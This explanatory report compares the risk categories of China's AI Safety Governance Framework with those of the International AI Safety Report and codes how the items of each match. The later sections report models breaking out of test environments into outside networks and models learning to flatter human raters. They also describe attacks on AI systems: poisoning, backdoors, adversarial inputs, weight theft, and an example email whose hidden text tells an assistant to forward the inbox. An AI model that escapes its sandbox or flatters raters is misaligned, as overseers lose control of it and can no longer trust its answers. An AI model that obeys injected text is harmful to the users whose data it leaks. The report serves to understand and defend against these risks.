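# How the Risk Categories in China's AI Safety Governance Framework Map onto the International AI Safety Report

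## The two documents and how each sorts risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese technical document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and sets out measures against them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards under the Standardization Administration of China, published the first version in September 2024 and has issued a new one each September since. The current version is 3.0, from September 2026.

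The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the report, and its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

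Both documents sort AI risks into a few classes, but the classes do not match. The contents pages of the first Framework and the first Report have no risk heading in common, although some of the entries under the headings look alike. Chinese standards writers and an international group of scientists may therefore worry about different things, or they may classify the same worries differently. Only an entry-by-entry comparison can show which, and a fair comparison depends on knowing who wrote each list, for what purpose, and what rule they used to divide it.

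### TC260 and the force of the Framework

TC260 is a standards body, not a regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. Part of its influence comes from the backing of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and online data. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Administration organized the release of version 1.0 of the framework during the annual cybersecurity awareness week, while TC260 led the drafting and gathered input from across the AI community.

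TC260 again organised the drafters for version 3.0 under the Administration's guidance, according to the release notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice names two of them, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Administration's own centre for data and technology support. The rest are research institutes, specialist bodies and companies. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, puts the total at 26 organisations.

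No company breaks the law by ignoring the Framework. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as guidance that regulators can still use as a standard when they supervise a firm. He also expects firms that follow it to earn more trust from customers. He made these points in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but cited no case in which a regulator had used the Framework as a standard.

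The Framework's influence through standards is easier to document. When TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024, SESEC, a project of European standards bodies that posts a standardisation expert in China, expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework's basic elements. It also called the Framework a "toolbox" that other countries could adapt. A year later, SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reported an example: TC260 was inviting experts to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, a subject that version 2.0 had just expanded. OhmyNews describes a sequence from the Framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to how individual firms rate their own systems.

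Industry bodies also have a part in this. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV that associations like his can bring users and security vendors together to write group standards, some of which may later become industry or national standards (央广网, China National Radio's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). A risk that TC260 names in September may therefore later appear in a standard that a customer writes into a contract, so the choice of which risks to name has some consequence.

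TC260 wrote the Framework for people who build, sell and use AI. Version 1.0 ends with separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes version 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector. According to SESEC, TC260 reorganized the guidelines in version 2.0 by stage of a system's life instead of by audience. Version 3.0 keeps this arrangement, with guidelines for research and development, deployment, operation and use.

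TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists risks in one of its five chapters and uses the same categories to organize its technical measures. The preface gives the core logic as risk classification, then technical response, then comprehensive governance. The chapter on technical measures repeats the headings of the risk chapter: inherent, application and derivative risks. Version 1.0 already matched risks to measures in this way. Under "real-world risks", for example, its measures include limiting a service to what its users need and tracing where a system ends up, to prevent its use in building weapons.

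### Bengio's panel and what the Report is for

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) give policymakers scientific information without recommending specific policies. The 2026 report's chapter on managing risk is organized by stage and technique rather than by class of risk. It covers institutional challenges, safeguards and monitoring, open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and the resilience of society. The report is meant to help policymakers with a dilemma. AI moves fast and evidence about its harms comes slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed.

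The British government commissioned the 2026 edition and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The writers have full discretion over the content, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose nominated members comment on drafts. Bengio and colleagues specify that, for the 2026 edition, the panel "provided technical feedback only".

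China is represented on the panel for the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition names Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's member. The 4 July 2025 version of the British government's notice of panel members, headed *International AI Safety Report*, still listed him, as a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation. The 2026 edition lists only the panel's countries and organisations, including China but not the United States, which had a member in 2025.

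The International AI Safety Report also has links to China outside the panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, served as senior advisers to both editions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, was in both writing groups. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 text but is not listed among the 2026 reviewers. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment article on TC260 quoted above, joined the 2026 writing group.

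People at Chinese institutions advised on the Report and helped write it, so comparing it with the Framework is not simply a matter of comparing a Western list with a Chinese one. But none of them spoke for TC260, and their involvement does not prove that Beijing agrees with any given heading in the Report. The Framework is much closer to an official position, since a standards committee issued it under a regulator's guidance. Version 1.0 lists protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests" among its principles, an aim that an international scientific review could hardly adopt.

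### What the Framework divides by

In 2024 TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework divided AI risks into two categories. Inherent risks arise in the technology itself, from its models and algorithms, training data, chips or underlying software. Application risks arise when people use AI, whether carelessly or with intent to harm. In 2025 TC260 added a third category, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society, the environment and ethics.

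| Class | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Framework 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Models and algorithms; data; AI systems | Class kept | Models; algorithms; data; computing facilities and runtime environment |
| Application risks | Cyberspace; real world; cognition; ethics | Class kept | AI agents; embodied AI; effects on cybersecurity; further headings |
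| Derivative risks | No such class | Class added; matter includes jobs, energy and resources, ethical concerns | Class kept; matter includes society, environment, culture, ethics, escape from human control |

The entries for derivative risks describe what the class contains and are not headings. The table lists only classes for version 2.0 because SESEC's account gives no further detail. For 3.0, the headings of the application class are certain up to section 2.2.3, on cybersecurity. The wording and order of the later headings, and of those in the derivative class, are unconfirmed. OhmyNews confirms that several older entries remain in 3.0, but mostly gives no section numbers for them. These entries include cognitive warfare, "information cocoons" (the narrowing of what a person sees through personalised feeds), threats to ideological security, and the gap between people with and without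 access to AI.

In the table, "embodied AI" means AI that acts through a physical body, such as a warehouse robot or a vehicle. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools and accounts, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Version 1.0 had no heading for either. Wen explained the change in his CCTV interview by saying that people used to project the physical world into the digital one, and now what an agent does in the digital world also affects the physical one. The English half of version 3.0 calls the third class "secondary safety risks" in the chapter on risks and "derivative safety risks" in the chapter on measures, but the Chinese word, 衍生, is the same in both.

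The lettered items under the headings are short paragraphs, each on one risk. Version 1.0 has 26 items, thirteen in each class. The inherent class grew to seventeen in 3.0, mostly because the data items increased from four to seven. Readers looking up an item by number should check the version first, because the risks moved from chapter 3 in 1.0 to chapter 2 in 3.0. Matching subsections can also cover different topics, since section 3.2.2 of 1.0 is about real-world risks and section 2.2.2 of 3.0 is about embodied AI.

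The three classes sort risks by where they come from. The reasoning is clearest at the start of the risk chapter in 3.0, where TC260 describes AI in three ways. AI is the latest product of information technology and, like all such products, has flaws and weak points, which gives the inherent class. AI is also a tool for raising productivity, and people misuse and abuse tools, which gives the application class. Finally, AI is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it can disturb social structures, the environment, culture and ethical norms, and might even slip out of human control, which gives the derivative class.

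The Framework classifies risks by whether they come from the technology or from its use, regardless of anyone's intent. Sabotaging training data is malicious, but the Framework lists it as a data risk in the inherent class because it exploits a weakness in the technology. An office worker who pastes trade secrets into a chatbot means no harm, but her mistake is an application risk, in the same class as the use of AI for terrorism.

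The distinction between inherent and application risks is also used outside the committee. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), a paper in a Chinese engineering journal, traces the risks of large language models to two triggers, the model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside, and arrives at the same two categories. Xi Jinping drew a similar distinction at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said the authorities should watch both "intrinsic and derivative risks", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

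Below the top-level categories, TC260 sorts risks differently. The four headings for application risks in 1.0 are based on the domain where harm occurs: cyberspace, the real world, people's minds, and ethics. The new headings in 3.0 mix kinds of system ("AI agents" and "embodied AI") with a domain of harm ("effects on cybersecurity"). This is untidy, but it suits readers looking for measures, since the maker of a warehouse robot can go straight to the part on robots.

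### What the Report divides by

The Report uses the same three classes in both editions. Malicious use covers harm that someone intentionally causes with AI. Malfunctions cover harm that arises because an AI system fails or acts in ways no one intended. Systemic risks come from wide use of AI across society and the economy, even when no one intends harm and every system works. The topics within the classes have changed considerably, and the table lists them from the contents pages of both editions.

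| Class | Report, 2025 edition (13 topics) | Report, 2026 edition (8 topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
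| Systemic risks | Labour market risks; global AI R&D divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright infringement | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report drops the earlier edition's sections on bias, the research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and adds one on human autonomy. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns such as fairness and privacy to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. A note in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as matters that only the earlier edition addressed. A topic's absence from the 2026 edition is therefore weak evidence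 that Bengio and colleagues think it unimportant.

A reader who uses only the 2026 edition of the Report will conclude that the Framework covers discrimination and the Report does not, while a reader who uses the 2025 edition will conclude that both do. Summaries that cite "the Report" without a year are therefore of little use for this comparison. The series also includes an interim report, published in May 2024 before the first full edition, and Key Updates, which Bengio's team publishes between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) introduces the first Key Update as a shorter, focused report on the most important developments between full editions. That update covers new capabilities and what they mean for a few critical risks, and has no classification to compare with TC260's.

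### Overlaps, and the difference in scope

Neither list is a clean partition, in which every risk would have exactly one place.

The Framework can list the same harm more than once because it sorts risks by origin, and a single harm often begins as a flaw, passes through a use and ends as a social effect. Version 1.0 lists discrimination three times: as bias in algorithms and training data, as discriminatory content that AI generates, and as the unequal treatment of social groups that someone has profiled with AI. Data leaks appear among the data risks and again under improper use by staff. AI-assisted hacking has its own item in the cyberspace group and appears again in the real-world group, where the item on dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) includes cyber weapons.

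Version 3.0 also describes one behaviour, AI acting beyond its instructions, in two sections. In the section on models, TC260 describes models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems, and treats this as a flaw of the model. In the section on cybersecurity, it describes advanced models that broke out of test environments and connected to external networks, and treats this as a threat to networks.

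The Report's classes overlap for a different reason. They depend on a person's intent, a machine's failure and the scale of the effect, so a single event can fit all three. One of the systemic topics in the 2025 edition, "market concentration and single points of failure", concerns a failure that spreads because too many people rely on too few systems. The same edition lists privacy as a systemic topic, although a thief who extracts personal data with AI acts with intent, and a chatbot that reveals somebody's address has malfunctioned. The Report assigns each topic to one class, but the 2025 edition discusses how open-weight models affect the other risks in a separate section outside the three classes.

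That separate section goes back to a distinction in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which defines a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and a "cross-cutting risk factor" as a condition that contributes to several risks. Quite a few of TC260's items would count as factors under that definition. Unexplainable model reasoning and careless labelling of training data, for example, make various harms more likely but are not harms themselves. TC260 has no reason to separate the two, because a standards committee wants to list whatever an engineer might fix. Its inherent class is therefore longer than it would be under the Interim Report's distinction.

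The two documents also differ in scope. The Framework covers AI of every kind. Version 1.0 mentions self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and systems that tailor information to a user's habits, all of which can be built for a single purpose. The Report covers only general-purpose AI, and its 2026 edition covers only the most capable of those systems. Two entries with nearly the same name may therefore cover different systems. For example, an accident involving a driverless car that runs on specialised software falls within the Framework's scope but outside the Report's.

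### The four relations

The comparison is based on the 26 items of Framework 1.0. This is the shortest version with a complete set of lettered items, and it makes it easiest to see what later versions moved. Each item can relate to the sections of the Report in one of four ways.

The scheme borrows from IR 8477, a method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024 for mapping the requirements of one security standard to those of another. In one of its mapping styles, which takes its terms from set theory, a concept in one document can be equal to a concept in the other, a subset of it, a superset of it, partly overlapping with it, or unrelated to it. The scheme used here merges subset and superset, which leaves four relations, and gives the direction in words where it matters.

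- Equal: the item and the section have the same scope. The item on abuse of AI for cyberattacks and the Report's section on cyberattacks are about as close as two entries get.
- Contained: one lies wholly inside the other. TC260's item on unreliable output, which concerns models that present untruths as fact, fits inside the Report's section on reliability.
- Overlapping: they share part of their matter, and each has something that the other lacks. The item on challenges to the traditional social order covers employment, as does the Report's section on labour markets, but it also covers attitudes to having children.
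- Unmatched: no section corresponds. TC260 has an item on states that use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software, and neither edition of the Report has a section on that.

NIST's method assumes that both documents consist of fairly precise statements. But TC260's items are paragraphs of two or three sentences and the Report's sections run to several pages, so the codes are judgements, and some could reasonably be different. A few rules keep them consistent.

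The comparison uses what the texts describe, not their titles. A passing mention in a section on another subject does not count as a match. A section in either edition of the Report does count, and the edition is named if only one has it. "Unmatched" means that neither edition has such a section. Where an item names a flaw, the comparison uses the harm that TC260 attaches to it, because otherwise half of the inherent class would be excluded by definition alone.

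The codes compare kinds of harm and ignore kinds of system, except where an item is plainly about narrow AI. TC260's items cover all AI and the Report's sections cover only part of it, so if the codes also compared systems, no item could equal a section and nearly every match would be coded "contained". An item can have different codes for different sections. Doubtful codes are marked "doubtful", along with the reading that would change them.

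### One fraudulent phone call in both schemes

Suppose a fraudster collects recordings of a company's finance director, clones the voice with AI, then phones an accounts clerk and orders an urgent transfer. The clerk recognises the voice and makes the transfer.

Under the Report, this case is malicious use because somebody intended the harm and used AI to cause it. The classification is the same even though the cloning software worked perfectly. The 2026 edition places scams and fraud under the first topic of that class, AI-generated content and criminal activity. In the 2025 edition, the nearest heading is "harm to individuals through fake content", which fits slightly less well because a company loses the money.

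Framework 1.0 classifies the call as an application risk, but several items below that level apply to it. Three are in the cyberspace group. The first covers false information in generated content that threatens people's property, and the second covers lifelike audio that misleads listeners and can defeat voice recognition. The third covers cyberattacks, and TC260 includes social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or money) among their methods. The real-world group also has an item on AI in illegal and criminal activities, but there TC260 mentions only terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, not fraud. The money leaves a real bank account, yet the items that fit best are in the cyberspace group, so here TC260 departs from its rule of sorting by where the harm occurs and sorts by medium.

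The measures do not match the headings very well either. For cyberspace risks, version 1.0 recommends protecting models from tampering and making sure that outputs respect the law on sensitive data, neither of which would have helped the clerk. Clear labelling of AI output might have helped if the fraudster's software had applied it, but that measure is listed under inherent risks. Better tools for detecting generated content would also help, but TC260 lists them under cognitive risks, with cognitive warfare in mind. A company that looked for measures only under the heading for its risk would miss both.

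In Version 3.0, TC260 added an item on the failure of safety mechanisms to the section on models, and notes that users of open-source models can weaken or remove these mechanisms. If the fraudster used a voice model whose safety mechanisms had been weakened or removed, the framework now classifies part of the call's risk as inherent.

If a company's own automated telephone assistant read out a wrong account number and a customer paid a stranger, the loss could be the same as in the fraud. The Report would class this case under malfunctions, as a reliability problem, instead of malicious use, because nobody intended the harm. Intent has little effect on classification in TC260's Framework 1.0, where the case remains an application risk, through an item on model errors that endanger users' property, and also touches the inherent class through the item on unreliable output.

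TC260's item on misleading users is therefore coded as overlapping with the Report's 2026 section on AI-generated content and criminal activity. Both cover faked voices, but TC260 also covers people who do not realise they are chatting with a machine, where there may be no crime, and the Report also covers blackmail and sexual images made without consent. The items on content safety and criminal activities are coded as overlapping for similar reasons. The item on cyberattacks still matches the Report's section on cyberattacks and relates to the section on criminal content only through social engineering. One phone call thus falls under four items in the Framework and one section in the Report, so the number of items that match a section is a poor measure of how much importance either document gives the harm.

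## Inherent risks compared with malfunctions

The Report's malfunctions category is the closest match to TC260's inherent risks, and both names suggest a technical fault. The categories differ because TC260 classifies risks by where a weakness lies, while the Report classifies them by what goes wrong.

The Chinese word translated as "inherent" is 内生 (*neisheng*), literally "arising from within". When version 1.0 came out, the China Media Project translated it as "endemic" and explained the class as risks that belong to AI by nature, as opposed to misuse. TC260 wrote of "inherent technical flaws" in that version, and by version 3.0 it considered them unavoidable. An inherent risk is therefore a weakness in the technology, regardless of who or what triggers it.

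Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intended. A malfunction is an event in which the system fails to work as intended.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the people who labelled the training examples often marked chest pain as minor. Under TC260's scheme, the risk exists from the start as a fault in data annotation, which an engineer could find by checking the labels. The malfunction occurs later, when a patient with chest pain waits too long for a reply.

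One malfunction can have several inherent sources. The International AI Safety Report describes an AI system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed, and lists this once, as a hallucination. Under TC260's list, possible sources of the same error include false training data, poor labelling, the model's tendency to present untruths as fact, and perhaps an attacker who altered the data. An inherent weakness can also lead to harm without a malfunction, since a stolen model may work perfectly for the thief. An inherent risk in TC260's list will therefore seldom have exactly the same scope as a section on malfunctions in the report.

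*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in the research literature. Some researchers trace a risk to its technical causes in data, algorithms and models, which helps engineers repair systems. Others study the resulting harm to fairness, people's rights or culture, which helps people who write policy. Jia and colleagues complain that little connects the two kinds of work. TC260's inherent class belongs with the work on causes.

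### Codes for twelve items

The table classifies 12 of the 13 inherent risks in Framework 1.0. The other, that foreign governments could cut off supplies of chips and software, belongs with the risks that appear in only one scheme.

Some of the relevant material in the Report is outside the main text of its risk sections. The 2026 edition has two titled boxes on attacks against AI systems, and its chapter on risk management covers several of TC260's subjects. The coding includes this material because a titled box or subsection is more than a passing mention. The table marks any code that depends on this material as "doubtful".

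| Item in Framework 1.0 | Closest matter in the Report | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models and algorithms** | | | |
| Explainability | 2026: technical and institutional challenges | Overlapping, doubtful | Both link unexplained outputs to weak accountability, but the Report's text is not in a risk section |
| Bias and discrimination | 2025: bias | Contained | One section of the Report covers a subject that TC260 spreads over three items |
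| Robustness | 2026: reliability | Contained, doubtful | Failure on unfamiliar inputs is in the main text, malicious interference mainly in a box |
| Stealing and tampering | 2026: cyberattacks (box) | Overlapping, doubtful | Tampering and backdoors are common to both; TC260 adds lost trade secrets and intellectual property |
| Unreliable output | 2026: reliability | Contained | Hallucination is one of several failures in the section |
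| Adversarial attack | 2026: reliability (box); safeguards | Overlapping, doubtful | Both cover inputs designed to mislead a model, but the reliability section is mainly about unintended failures |
| **Data** | | | |
| Illegal collection and use | 2025: privacy | Overlapping | Personal data are common to both; TC260 includes other data |
| Improper content and poisoning | 2025: copyright; 2026: cyberattacks (box) | Overlapping | The Report separates infringing content from deliberate corruption |
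| Unregulated annotation | 2025: bias; 2026: reliability | Overlapping | The harm is wrong or biased output, which falls partly under each section |
| Data leakage | 2025: privacy; 2026: reliability | Overlapping | TC260 includes leaks through attacks as well as through mishandling |
| **AI systems** | | | |
| Defects and backdoors | 2026: cyberattacks (box) | Overlapping, doubtful | The box covers components that attackers alter; TC260 adds accidental flaws |
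| Computing infrastructure | None | Unmatched, doubtful | The 2025 section on single points of failure comes nearest, and a generous reader could call it an overlap |

No item matches a section exactly. Three fall entirely within a section, eight overlap partly, and one has no match. Counting only the main text of the risk sections would leave four more items unmatched: explainability, stealing and tampering, adversarial attack, and defects and backdoors. The last three concern attacks, so the result depends a good deal on how one treats attacks on AI systems.

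### Hallucination and robustness

The two categories match most closely on unreliable output. TC260 describes hallucination in a single sentence and gives no evidence of how often it happens. Bengio and colleagues report documented harm from AI failures, including medical misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

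Jia and colleagues use a different study as a test case, in which researchers asked a chatbot built into a search engine ten questions about each of the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and expert assessors judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. The two studies asked different models different questions, so their percentages are not comparable, but both found dangerous errors.

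Newer models recall facts better, as Bengio and colleagues show with scores on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. But they note that leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover models released this year. They also warn that test scores can hide unreliable behaviour. In one experiment, models tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable models.

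In its item on robustness, TC260 describes models that perform worse when their surroundings change, and attributes this to the size and non-linearity of deep neural networks, the layered networks behind most current AI. (In a non-linear system, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output.) Bengio and colleagues call the same problem "out-of-distribution failure", meaning failure on inputs unlike those in training, and give the example of a system that misclassifies images when the lighting or background changes.

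The two documents take fairly similar views on remedies. Bengio and colleagues describe several partial ones, such as letting a model look up information in an external database before it answers, or piloting a system in a restricted environment. None of these, alone or combined, makes a system reliable enough for critical uses. TC260 takes much the same view in 3.0, explaining that a model fits a complex world from limited data and that statistical decisions cannot be absolutely reliable. In 1.0, the measure that deals most directly with untruthful outputs appears under another heading, cognitive risks.

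The Report's reliability section also covers failures that Framework 1.0 does not list among its inherent risks. AI agents misuse tools or lose track of what they were doing, and when several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others. Agents built on the same underlying model may also fail in the same way at the same time. Version 3.0 does cover agents that misread an instruction, drift from a plan or store distorted memories, but TC260 classes these as application risks, even if nobody has misused the agent. Under the Report's definition, an agent that misreads its task has malfunctioned.

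### Explainability and bias

Explainability is the first item on TC260's list. AI models reach their outputs by a process too complex for anyone to predict or trace, so when something goes wrong, engineers cannot quickly correct it and nobody can easily establish who is responsible.

The International AI Safety Report describes the same problem but does not list it as a risk. Its chapter on risk management treats the problem as a gap in scientific understanding. The information a model uses is spread across billions or trillions of parameters, so researchers often cannot work out how a given input led to a given output. In mature safety-critical industries, products often have to meet a measurable standard of reliability. AI developers cannot yet give that kind of assurance, which makes it harder to write testing standards or assign liability.

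TC260's approach has a practical advantage because each risk it lists comes with a measure that someone has to carry out. The measure here is to keep improving explainability until developers can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and outputs. Researchers cannot yet do this. According to Bengio and colleagues, techniques for interpreting a model's internal workings need major simplifying assumptions, can mislead people who use them wrongly, and have seen little use in production systems.

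Jia and colleagues limit inherent risks to those a user can see, such as models that give confident advice beyond their competence or cannot show where a conclusion came from. They judge severity by setting, rating unsourced medical information a high risk and a vague answer to a general knowledge question a low one. Under this definition, most inherent risks would fit in the Report's section on reliability.

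The 2025 International AI Safety Report classed bias as a malfunction, and the AI Safety Governance Framework classed it as an inherent risk, so both treated biased output as a defect of the system. The Framework's category also includes prejudices that designers introduce on purpose, because the fault is still in the algorithm. The Framework lists discrimination as a wider effect on society separately, among the ethical risks.

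The 2026 edition dropped the section on bias but still covers the subject elsewhere. One of its examples of hallucination is a model that gave inaccurate and biased medical information. The risk management chapter also compares AI companies' safety frameworks, at least two of which cover discrimination alongside cyberattacks and other malicious uses. Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

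### Data that someone should not have, or should not have lost

TC260 classes unlawful data collection as an inherent risk because its data heading covers how a developer obtained the data as well as what is in them. But if a company collects personal data without consent and trains a working model on them, nothing has malfunctioned. The word "inherent" fits badly here, because a company can avoid this risk by obeying the law but cannot avoid hallucination that way.

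The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped the sections on privacy and copyright but still covers some of their subject matter. Its list of reliability failures includes an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. TC260 would class that leak as a data risk. The 2025 edition would probably have covered it in the privacy section, under systemic risks, but the 2026 edition treats it as a malfunction.

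The International AI Safety Report discusses unlawful data collection in its chapter on risk management, which observes that developers usually disclose little about their training data. Some have good reasons, such as security or intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The report mainly objects that outsiders cannot judge how the data affect a model's safety, while TC260 objects in version 1.0 of its framework to the collection itself. By version 3.0 the two are closer, since TC260 has added an item on developers who keep no record of their training data or do not make sure that the sources are lawful.

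The documents agree more on what to remove from training data. In Version 1.0, TC260 tells developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Bengio and colleagues discuss such filtering as a safeguard and cite research in which it kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Filtering is expensive and error-prone, and it seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. TC260 lists filtering under inherent risks, although it is meant to prevent misuse.

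The Report has no section on annotation, but it discusses a related problem with training models on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they rate highly. The raters make mistakes and have biases, and a model can learn to flatter them instead of answering correctly. TC260 is concerned with similar human errors at an earlier stage, when people label the data.

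### Attacks on AI systems

Seven of the twelve items in the table mention attackers or some other form of malice. The attacks differ in method:

- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the training data, or documents that the system consults later.
- Backdoor: the attacker plants a hidden trigger that makes the model behave in a chosen way whenever the trigger appears.
- Adversarial example: the attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misreads it.
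- Prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page.
- Weight theft: the attacker copies the trained parameters ("weights") and so obtains the model.

These attacks fit neither of the Report's first two classes, malicious use and malfunctions. For example, a stranger might send an email with hidden text that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant might do so. The stranger intends harm, which suggests malicious use, but in the Report that means using AI to cause harm, and the stranger may have used only an email account. The assistant also acts against its owner's intentions, which suggests a malfunction, but the reliability section is mainly about unintended failures, and the stranger caused this one deliberately.

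The International AI Safety Report covers attacks on AI systems in boxes. The box in its section on cyberattacks explains that AI systems can be targets as well as tools, and describes prompt injection, poisoned databases, and components that attackers alter before deployment. It emphasizes tampering, or interfering with a system's development to change its later behavior. An individual or small group might tamper with a very capable model to gain secret influence over it, though nobody has established whether this is feasible in practice. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some expect such objectives to become harder to detect as models improve, while others think security measures will be enough.

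The box in the reliability section explains that prompt injection is hard to stop because the attacker's instructions arrive in outside content, which neither the user nor the developer controls.

Most of the evidence is in a third place, the section on technical safeguards. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other contributors. Figures that developers reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show that the success rate of prompt injection, when the attacker has ten attempts, fell over that period but remained fairly high. Nearly all developers of leading models now use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist, but attackers keep finding new methods.

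The 2026 edition therefore covers attacks on AI systems in some detail, but none of its eight risk topics is about them, so a reader would miss the subject from the contents page alone. TC260 spreads the attacks across three headings (models and algorithms, data, and AI systems), so its contents page is not much help either, but it names several of them directly in its list of items.

TC260 classes these attacks, like sabotaged training data, as inherent risks, but not all Chinese researchers agree. Jia and colleagues use the same Chinese names as TC260 for their two classes, but they count a risk as inherent if it comes from the model's own characteristics, usually without outside malice, and as an application risk if someone attacks or manipulates the system. They class poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples, prompt manipulation and the copying of a model by repeated queries as application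 risks, and hallucination, bias, lack of transparency and accidental leaks as inherent risks.

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on 523 cases from 2021 to 2024. Language models and human experts together placed 268 in the application class and 255 in the inherent class. The cases come from research papers, incident databases and technical reports, so the nearly even split is weak evidence of how common attacks are in everyday use.

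If TC260 drew the line where Jia and colleagues do, its inherent class would look much more like the Report's malfunctions. Hallucination and bias would match sections of the Report, with privacy the main exception. Much of the mismatch in the table comes from TC260's decision to count attacks as inherent, not from a general difference between Chinese and international thinking.

The decision affects who seems responsible for the defence. Calling an attack an inherent risk directs attention to the developer, who can repair the software and protect the weights. That is reasonable for tampering, but less so for prompt injection, because a developer can train the model to resist but cannot remove hostile text from other people's websites. Jia and colleagues recommend that operators check where models and data come from to prevent poisoning. Against prompt manipulation, they recommend layered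 filters and strict limits on what the system may do. A company that uses someone else's model could do most of this.

### What version 3.0 changed

The table shows where TC260 put the subjects from 1.0 when it rearranged the inherent class, and which items in 3.0 had no predecessor there.

| Heading in 3.0 | Items in 3.0 | Closest inherent item in 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Hallucinated output | Unreliable output |
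| | Unreliable safety mechanisms | None |
| | Injection attacks | Adversarial attack; tampering and backdoors |
| | Behaviour that departs from expectations | None (see loss of control) |
| Algorithms | Explainability; bias; robustness | The same three items |
| Data | Improper content; poisoning | One joint item |
| | Incomplete annotation | Unregulated annotation |
| | Improper processing | Illegal collection; data leakage |
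| | Unclear sources | Partly illegal collection |
| | Inaccurate information about individuals | None |
| | Defects in synthetic data | None |
| Computing facilities and runtime environment | Computing facilities | Computing infrastructure; theft |
| | Components | Defects and backdoors |
| | Supply chain | Supply chain |

Attacks remain in the inherent class, but TC260 has rearranged them. Weight theft is now a computing risk that could arise from a flaw in a chip or in the software that allocates computing power. Poisoning now includes corruption after deployment, for example of web sources or an agent's memory. The hidden text in the email example could count as an injection attack on the model. The same text on a web page could also count as poisoned data. If it hijacked an agent's goal, it would fall under the AI agents heading in the application class, where Jia and colleagues would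 put such an attack in any case.

Synthetic data are computer-generated data, often produced with another AI model, that replace real-world data. If developers add them to the training set without checking them, rare cases can disappear and errors can build up over successive rounds of training, until the model performs worse. TC260 also warns that someone might reconstruct the original data from the synthetic version and expose sensitive information. Under the rules used for the 1.0 items, this item would overlap with the Report's section on reliability and, because of the possible leak, with the 2025 section on privacy.

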